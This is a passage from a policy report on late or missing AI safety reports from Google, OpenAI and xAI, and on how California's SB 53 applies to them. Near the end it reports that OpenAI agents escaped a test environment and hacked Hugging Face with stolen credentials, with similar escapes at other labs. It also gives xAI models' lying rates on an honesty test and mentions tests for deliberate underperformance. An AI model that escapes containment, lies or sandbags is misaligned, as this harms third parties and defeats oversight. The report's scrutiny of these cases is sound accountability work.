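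A real audit would cover more models than this, but far fewer than the 4,209 trials in the 2020 American count. A single disputed release could noticeably change a company's score, so a list of models and dates would be more useful than the percentage. If the deadline allows any time after launch, the audit would need to treat models released shortly before it separately, because their reports may not be due yet.

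The auditor would also have to save copies of companies' web pages from launch day onwards. Wang and colleagues found that companies often retire documents or put them several layers deep on their websites, and a company may add a missing test to an old report without marking the change.

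## AI models released without their safety report: Google, OpenAI and xAI

Google published its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days late, counting from the first day ordinary users could try the model. It is the best-documented late report, because journalists, campaigners and members of the British parliament all asked Google to explain the delay.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and said it beat rival systems on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On almost any reading, that performance brought the model under both the White House and Seoul commitments. As Nolan and Kahn point out, Google had also agreed in October 2023 to follow a G7 code of conduct under which developers should report what their advanced systems can and can't do. On release day, Google published nothing about its safety tests.

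On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental had no model card because it was an "experimental" release. According to TIME, she said that Google gives such models a limited release, collects feedback and improves them, then publishes the card at the production launch. She added that Google had already run its safety tests.

The release was broad. A few days before Doshi spoke, Google had given the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. The "Preview" version that followed on 16 April was essentially the same model, according to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. If so, the public had spent three weeks using a model very close to the one Google considered ready for a model card.

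Under the policy Doshi described, a model that stays experimental never needs a card, however many people use it. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April. Fortune described it as six pages long and TIME as eight. On the first page, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It deferred the most important test results, those on dangerous capabilities, to separate reports, which it promised "at regular cadences", with one "coming soon".

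Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager". The model card had no detailed results from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous help, such as instructions for a bioweapon. Bankston said Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

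Launching the model before finishing the tests would be the more serious failing, because Google had promised in Seoul to assess a model's risks before deploying it. If the tests were complete, as Google said, it had the results on 25 March and chose not to release them. Staff may have tested the model well enough to approve the launch without having written up the results yet. That would be more innocent, but Google knew the launch date and could have scheduled time to write them up.

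On 28 April, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists two pages on general safety evaluations, eight on frontier risks and half a page on outside testing. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, though not enough to count as dangerous. The new version mentioned "third-party external testers" for the first time but didn't name them. A longer technical report followed in late June.

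Google published its first document, a model card, 22 days late. A second version with detailed results on dangerous capabilities was 34 days late, and the full technical report was about three months late. The first card would have met a deadline of 30 days after release, but the second version would have missed it.

This sequence is hard to reconstruct from Google's list, which shows only when each card was last updated. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 27 June 2025, three months after the release. PauseAI worked out the order of events from archived copies of the two April versions.

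### The letter from 60 lawmakers

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter signed by 60 UK parliamentarians from several parties. The signers included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and, according to Fortune, of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

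The signers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. They also asked it to name the government agencies and outside groups that tested each model, and to give the dates of testing. Joseph Miller, the branch's director, told TIME that other companies' apparent violations concerned him too. The group had focused on Google because its AI division, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London.

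Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. A spokesperson said that its models undergo rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and by other outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Gemini 2.5, the spokesperson said, was "no exception". Google had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

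However, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the public release on 25 March. The institute's findings could still have led to later fixes, but they couldn't have affected the decision to release the model, although a reader of the spokesperson's first statement could easily have assumed otherwise.

The weaker part of PauseAI's case that Google broke its word concerns the first Seoul commitment, to assess risks before deployment and to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it ran internal tests before the release, and the words "as appropriate" largely let the company decide what role outsiders play. A late report is only indirect evidence of late testing, and PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment.

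PauseAI has a stronger case on the eighth commitment, which is to explain what part outsiders play in risk assessment. Google did not explain this when reporters asked in April, and according to PauseAI, it did not name the testers or say whether governments were involved in any of the reports it published up to June. It gave the explanation in August, five months after releasing the model. The commitment sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it eventually complied, but it had refused for months to answer a simple question.

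The promise to report a model's capabilities has no deadline either, and Google did report them. But if Google meant to publish within two months of release, it could have said so when it signed.

Requiring a safety report on the day of release may lead staff to rush their evaluations to meet the launch date, so a short grace period for writing up the results makes sense. Extending it to the evaluations themselves makes much less sense, because companies had already promised to assess risks before deployment.

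The letter carried less authority than the one a House of Commons committee sent to British universities about missing trial results. The people who signed the letter to Google acted as individuals and couldn't require the company to appear before them. Google published the card for its next flagship model on time, but by then it had also faced months of bad press, and California was about to introduce a disclosure law. The letter may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from those of the press coverage and the California law.

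### Gemini 3 and the Deep Think update

That next flagship was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025, according to its model card. Google also published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) that month, covering the severe risks named in the company's safety framework. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, was still disappointed that Google hadn't named its outside testers at release. On 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the groups that had tested Gemini 3.

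Google was more cautious with Deep Think, a mode that lets the model reason for longer before it answers. The company said in its launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, that safety testers would get the mode before paying subscribers. It had also given the previous version of Deep Think its own model card, dated 1 August 2025.

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgraded Deep Think without a new system card. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, asked whether he had missed the card. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes his complaint about the "really bad incentives" when companies that disclose risks attract scrutiny and those that disclose nothing get "a free pass".

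Under its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google assesses a new frontier model's risks when it first deploys the model externally. It promises to evaluate later versions if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted by Gallagher. Google's spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Google still maintained that the upgrade did not trigger the framework's requirements.

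On 19 February, a week after upgrading Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published its model card the same day. The trade press article *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation. Gallagher infers that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to an older model's evaluation.

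That inference is plausible, but Google's first answer may have been imprecise rather than false. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro. If a company can describe a substantially improved model as a version of the old one, its framework has to depend on measured changes in ability, because the name is a poor guide to them.

The card does contain the missing evaluation, and most of it concerns Deep Think. Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards, and lower alert thresholds meant as warnings. With Deep Think, the model stayed below the alert thresholds for help with weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In cybersecurity it passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but remained below the critical level. Deep Think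 did worse on the cybersecurity tests than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computing.

Google's decision that the upgrade was safe to release therefore looks sound on its own tests, but its position that the upgrade did not require evaluation is harder to defend. On a set of AI research tasks scored relative to human experts, the new model averaged 1.27, up from 1.04. In one task, it cut a training program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google's alert thresholds depend on abilities like these, yet Google released the upgrade to the public a week before it published the results.

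Google published the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card on time, but the card is incomplete by itself. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations, acceptable uses and most safeguards. Readers who want everything on the White House list have to combine at least two documents and trust that the older one still applies.

Google revised its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, found that the new text makes it clearer when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model.

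### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 in stages, which makes the start date less obvious. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first model of the family on 30 September 2026. At first only approved cybersecurity partners could use it, through the Fairwind Program, and wider access followed on 13 October, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Early access gives defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

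The model card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October. Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, runs to more than 90 pages, while the report Google first published for Gemini 2.5 Pro had six or eight. It has separate sections on outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, and another on whether the model detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

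Argon's report was on time when measured against the date of public release. The cybersecurity partners had already used the model for 13 days by then, but the White House commitment covers only public releases, and Google may have given its partners safety information privately.

Google's record on Gemini 4 Carbon, a stronger model, is less reassuring. Google gave it to selected cyber defenders on 28 October without a technical report. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. On 23 November, Google's list of model cards still had no entry for Carbon.

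Google may have published a card that its list didn't yet include, or it may regard Argon's report as covering the whole family. In the second case, Bankston's worry about reports issued once per model family would apply. Franzen cites an independent index of AI models on which Carbon scored 59 points and Argon 50. Google also presented Carbon as an advance in cybersecurity in particular, so test results for Argon can't establish how much Carbon would help a hacker.

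### OpenAI's Deep Research and GPT-4.1

In February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI said it had done "rigorous safety testing" but published the system card 22 days after the release, by TIME's count. The statement doesn't explain the delay, though it might reassure users that OpenAI hadn't skipped the tests. If the tests were finished by the launch, OpenAI could have published at least a summary then.

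OpenAI's delay in publishing a report on Deep Research was as long as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro but drew much less attention, perhaps partly because Deep Research was a tool built with a model rather than a new flagship. The White House text refers to "model public releases", so OpenAI could have argued that it owed no report for a tool. It published one anyway, which suggests that it considered the tool important enough to need one.

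In April 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which GPT-4.1 does not do.

OpenAI's position is defensible under the Seoul wording, which covers only models that at least match the best. It is weaker under the White House text if the "current" frontier means that of July 2023, which included GPT-4. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which came after GPT-4. The company relied on the reading in which the frontier moves as models improve, which lets a developer publish less each time it releases a stronger model.

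There was reason to want a safety report for GPT-4.1 whether or not the wording required one. OpenAI's safety evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1, which was more capable, exceeded that level. A model can be less capable than the best available system and still be more dangerous than the last model with published test results.

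It is also reasonable to expect reports on lesser models. Google publishes model cards even for small, cheap models such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These cards can be shorter than those for flagship models, and OpenAI could have published a similarly short one for GPT-4.1.

In the same week, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a safety report, on the day Google published its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI could evidently publish a report on release day when it accepted that one was due. According to TIME, GPT-5 also had its report on release day, in August 2025.

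OpenAI also changed its safety framework that week. It removed persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people's beliefs or actions, from the risks it would assess before a release. Some experts praised the new text for explaining release decisions more clearly, but it alarmed others. A later report without a persuasion test would look incomplete only when checked against the old framework.

The main disputes over OpenAI's later models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, concern California's law.

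### xAI's framework and its Grok models

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that month that, in Gallagher's description, "largely consisted of placeholders", and it promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May. That date passed, and the fuller framework came out in August. Gallagher counts it as six months late because she measures from the Seoul deadline. By the date xAI had set for itself in the draft, it was about three months late.

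xAI can claim that its draft met the Seoul deadline, much as a European trial sponsor could meet the legal deadline by uploading a document without results. A tracker that recorded only whether a framework existed would have counted xAI as compliant in February.

xAI released Grok 4, then its flagship model, in July 2025. Its model card has the date 20 August, about six weeks after the release. Yet TIME reported on 29 August that xAI had still not released any safety report for Grok 4. TIME may have missed the card, or xAI may have posted it some time after the date on its cover. Either way, people had used the model for at least several weeks without a report. The only promise that applied to Grok 4 was the Seoul one, which has no deadline for reports on models.

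The new framework was first tested a week later, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK, above the framework's limit of 50%. MASK checks what a model takes to be true and then measures how often it asserts the opposite under pressure.

xAI's defence that the limit did not apply to a coding model has some merit, because people who use one mostly want working software and seldom ask about its beliefs. But programmers also let such models change files and run programs on their own, and rely on them for an honest account of what they have done. Gallagher similarly argues that the risk of losing control over a model is, if anything, greater when it acts as an agent. xAI could also have written an exception for coding models into its framework, which was only a week old.

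xAI's next major model came in just under the limit. Gallagher reports an "honesty rate" of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking and describes it as just below the threshold, so the figure must be the share of lies. The threshold may have pushed xAI to improve the model, or the company may have adjusted the model until it passed this one test, and a single score can't distinguish between the two. Either way, a model that lies 49% of the time complies with the rule.

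xAI published a MASK score for Grok Code Fast 1 that apparently broke the company's own safety rule, which is a different problem from failing to publish. It would probably have drawn less criticism if it had kept the score private. Calvin complained of this incentive in the Deep Think case. It makes a vague framework with few published numbers the safer choice for a company that cares about its reputation.

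xAI has continued to publish cards in 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, assesses malicious use and loss of control. It also covers the model's potential to help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, following the company's framework. The card's date can't establish whether it was on time, since that depends on when the public first had access to Grok 4.20. But it does test for the dangers that readers would expect in a frontier model's report, at a company that a year earlier had only a placeholder framework.

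### The delays side by side

The table shows the time from the first day of general public access to the first safety report of any kind, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's short first card counts as its report. Most of the Google dates come from Google's own pages, and the OpenAI dates come from Fortune and TIME. The table also includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a system card on release day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* covered its launch alongside Gemini 3 Pro's.

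| Model | Public release | First safety report | Days late | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 | It had done "rigorous safety testing" |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | – | It was "not a frontier model" |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 | – |
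| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 | About 42 | No explanation found |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | Same day | 0 | – |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 0 | – |
| Google Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | 7 | Earlier evaluations applied |
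| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | 0 | – |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 0 | – |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Not on Google's list by 23 November | At least 13, unless published elsewhere | No explanation found |

Half of the twelve rows show a report published on release day, but the sample is too selective to give a failure rate. Most of the late or missing reports are included because journalists or watchdogs noticed them, and the punctual ones are only a few examples for comparison. Google's list alone had 53 entries in November 2026, and nobody seems to have checked whether the reports for its image, music and robotics models were on time.

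The delays are also short compared with those in clinical trials, where many results never appeared. But three weeks matters more for an AI model than for a trial summary, because hundreds of millions of people can start using a model within days and its developer may replace it within months. Google publicly released Carbon four weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, so a report that arrives a month late may describe a model that is no longer the company's best.

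Google and OpenAI defended three of the late or missing reports by saying that the release didn't require one. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental and that Deep Think ran on a model it had already evaluated, while OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't at the frontier. Both companies relied on undefined terms to decide for themselves which releases needed a report. In these cases, neither used the exception in the White House text for results that would be irresponsible to publish.

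## California's law on AI safety disclosure in its first year

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to publish a safety report by the time they release a frontier model, or risk a fine. The White House and Seoul commitments set no such deadline. The law also requires each large developer to follow its own published safety framework.

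SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's attempt to prevent catastrophes involving the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations Wiener's new bill was meant to put into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the new bill's approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

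### What companies have to publish

The White House and Seoul texts defined a frontier model by comparing it with other models, whereas California's law sets a computing threshold. Under the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. "Large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have the most extensive duties.

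OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it considered the model "not a frontier model". Under California's law, a company can't use that argument for a model above the computing threshold, even if it has better models. But developers often keep secret how much computing power they used, so outsiders may not be able to tell which models exceed the threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

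A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

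The framework must address ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models inside the company. The company sets the thresholds and decides what it will do when a model crosses them. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

The law calls a safety report a "transparency report", and a system card counts as one if it has the required contents. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outsiders took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. The White House list was broader because it included significant limitations in performance and societal risks such as bias.

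Large developers also owe the state two kinds of document that the public doesn't see:

| Document | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | Yes |
| Transparency report | No later than deployment | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
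| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | No |

Companies can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Under the White House commitments, a company could leave out a dangerous result without telling readers that anything was missing.

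The report's deadline depends on what counts as deployment. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Calling a public release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, therefore wouldn't postpone the report.

The definition may also cover limited releases. Google published Gemini 4 Argon's model card 13 days after approved cybersecurity partners got the model. If the partners were using it to secure their own software, and Google had published nothing earlier, the card was arguably late under SB 53, even though it met the White House standard. Google's list still had no card for Gemini 4 Carbon almost two weeks after that model's public release. Unless Google had published the required report elsewhere, it would need to argue that Carbon was neither a new model nor a "substantially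 modified" version of an old one.

Companies have a lot of control over what that second phrase means, because each one describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is large enough to need a report. California's law was already in force when Google released its upgraded Deep Think without a new card in February 2026. The law leaves room for Google's defence that the upgrade didn't trigger its framework.

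### Penalties and checks

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the state attorney general.

A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty covers missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements and failures to follow the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

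Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog such as The Midas Project can complain but can't sue. The FDA must send a trial sponsor a formal notice and wait 30 days before fining it, while the attorney general doesn't have to do either before suing. But the FDA's maximum fine grows with each day of delay, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether a report that is 100 days late counts as one violation or many.

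No one is responsible for routinely checking whether companies comply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The law also creates no register of models. Each company posts its reports on its own website, and anyone looking for a missing report must first find out that the model exists.

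### How companies wrote their own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both had detailed safety policies before SB 53 took effect. Each then wrote a separate document to comply with the law.

In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to add specified safeguards or pause if a model reached a specified level of capability. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its legal document. According to Gallagher, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She calls it "vague and discretionary".

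Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, and her article doesn't include Anthropic's reasons for the second document. One likely reason is legal risk. A company can face a penalty each time it falls short of its official framework, and an ambitious framework is easier to violate than a modest one. The law therefore gives companies a reason to draft cautiously even if they intend to do more.

The choice of document mattered less for Anthropic's most criticised change, its February 2026 decision to drop the promise to pause. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its legal framework, Anthropic could have removed the promise by publishing the new text and a justification. The choice would have mattered more if Anthropic had left a promise in the policy but broken it.

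In May 2026, four months after California's law took effect, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is designed to satisfy both that law and a European code of practice. The company also kept its older Preparedness Framework. When announcing the new document, OpenAI described the older one as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

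OpenAI has sensible reasons to have two documents. The Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law, and it doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold. OpenAI also wants to be able to revise it as the science develops. But readers now have to rely on the newer document to learn what OpenAI has to do, as opposed to what it currently does.

The one firm rule in that document is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose risks after safeguards exceed acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that reduce them sufficiently. But OpenAI decides which levels are acceptable, and it qualifies many of its other commitments. It applies "appropriate" safeguards, "may" consult outside experts, and uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

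Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has defended the freedom that SB 53 gives companies. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of the statute, but legislators could still require companies to name a safeguard of their own choosing for each danger threshold.

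The law also applies to voluntary policies to some extent. Its ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it wasn't could violate that ban, although it could plead good faith.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026, before OpenAI had written its second framework. The complaint was about safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. It was not about late disclosure, since OpenAI had published a system card in the week of the release.

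OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three kinds of test: professional hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High level, though it didn't consider the results definite proof, so it activated the associated safeguards as a precaution.

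The Midas Project argued that those safeguards should have included measures to catch a misaligned model, one that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had put these measures in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

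OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

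The system card makes OpenAI's position on autonomy harder to accept. OpenAI says there that the model can take on "long-running tasks" and showed "proficiency in autonomous operations" in the hacking tests. OpenAI may mean something more demanding by long-range autonomy, but it admits that it has no definitive way to measure this capability. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

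OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed the model had a high level of hacking ability because it couldn't rule that out, but concluded that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't definitively measure it. The substitute tests may have given OpenAI good grounds for that conclusion, but assuming the model had autonomy would have triggered the disputed safeguards.

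If the case reached court, the ambiguity would help OpenAI more against the charge of making misleading statements than against the charge of failing to follow its framework, because the law's good-faith exception covers only the first. On the second charge, a judge would have to decide what the Preparedness Framework meant, and SB 53 gives no rule for resolving unclear wording in a document that the defendant wrote.

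OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework and publishing its reasons, as the law allows. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because companies choose their own plans and can change them.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported further doubts about the same safeguards, with some experts questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented them for models it used widely inside the company.

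### The missing risk tiers

By September, the dispute was about OpenAI's new Frontier Governance Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, citing the releases of GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards assigned the model a risk tier from the framework, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

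Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every new model to one of three tiers in each of four risk categories, with different safeguards for each tier. But the framework's text lists no safeguards by tier, has no numbered tiers for harmful manipulation, and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

| Risk category | Frontier Governance Framework | GPT-6 Astra's system card, as Forlini describes it |
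|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers | No tier, but "critical" under the Preparedness Framework |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers | No tier |
| Harmful manipulation | No numbered tiers; the approach is "exploratory" | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | No tier |

The missing tier makes little practical difference for cyberattacks. The new framework defines Tier 2 in almost the same words that the GPT-5.3-Codex card uses for "High", and it describes a Tier 3 model as one that can carry out advanced attacks by itself. Readers who know that OpenAI rated Astra "critical", its highest level, can reasonably guess that the model belongs in Tier 3, though OpenAI could easily have confirmed this.

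Loss of control is more serious, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, according to The Midas Project. OpenAI does use the older framework to assess AI self-improvement, which is one part of loss of control in the newer framework. But readers couldn't learn from a self-improvement rating whether a model could evade monitoring or resist shutdown.

OpenAI says in its newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 required a summary in the transparency report. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its own framework, although it could argue that using the tiers wasn't "appropriate and practicable" for this model. That argument would be awkward because OpenAI had just rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, two months after OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment.

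OpenAI has a better defence on whether it had to publish a tier. The law requires a summary of the assessment and its results, but neither the law nor the framework expressly requires a tier number. OpenAI might also have covered relevant behaviour elsewhere in the cards, although Forlini found no section corresponding to any of the four categories.

OpenAI could also have put the loss-of-control assessment in a separate document, since the framework distinguishes the legally required report from the system card. SB 53 would still have required OpenAI to post that document on its website by release day. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was "confident" in its compliance and shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. The company also repeated that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation. OpenAI did not explain in either reply what happened to the assessment.

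The two disputes support the critics' charge that the binding documents commit companies to less. In February, The Midas Project could point to a specific rule in the Preparedness Framework on what a High cybersecurity rating should trigger. The Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent rule. If OpenAI released a similar model under the newer document alone, critics would have to show that its safeguards were not "appropriate", which is much harder to prove.

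### An attack that companies didn't have to report

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

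California considered the attack below SB 53's threshold for an incident report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway.

An attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside the law's definition of a "critical safety incident". The definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and nothing suggests that it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

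The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This part fits an escape better. But the deception must also show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and breaking into another company's servers doesn't in itself deceive OpenAI. According to Pho, Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original, broader draft.

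A month after announcing the attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had once opposed the law and was the first major AI lab to call for changes to it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it supported SB 53 as an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

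The proposal would fill a real but small gap. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. The definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but not an agent breaking into OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger rules to stop models from circumventing a developer's internal security.

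Neither request concerned the contents of system cards or the vague wording of frameworks. But in September, OpenAI backed four California bills, including one to create a framework for independent safety assessments and another to set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Independent assessments could address the lack of verification more directly if companies had to undergo them and publish the results.

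### The attorney general's lawsuit

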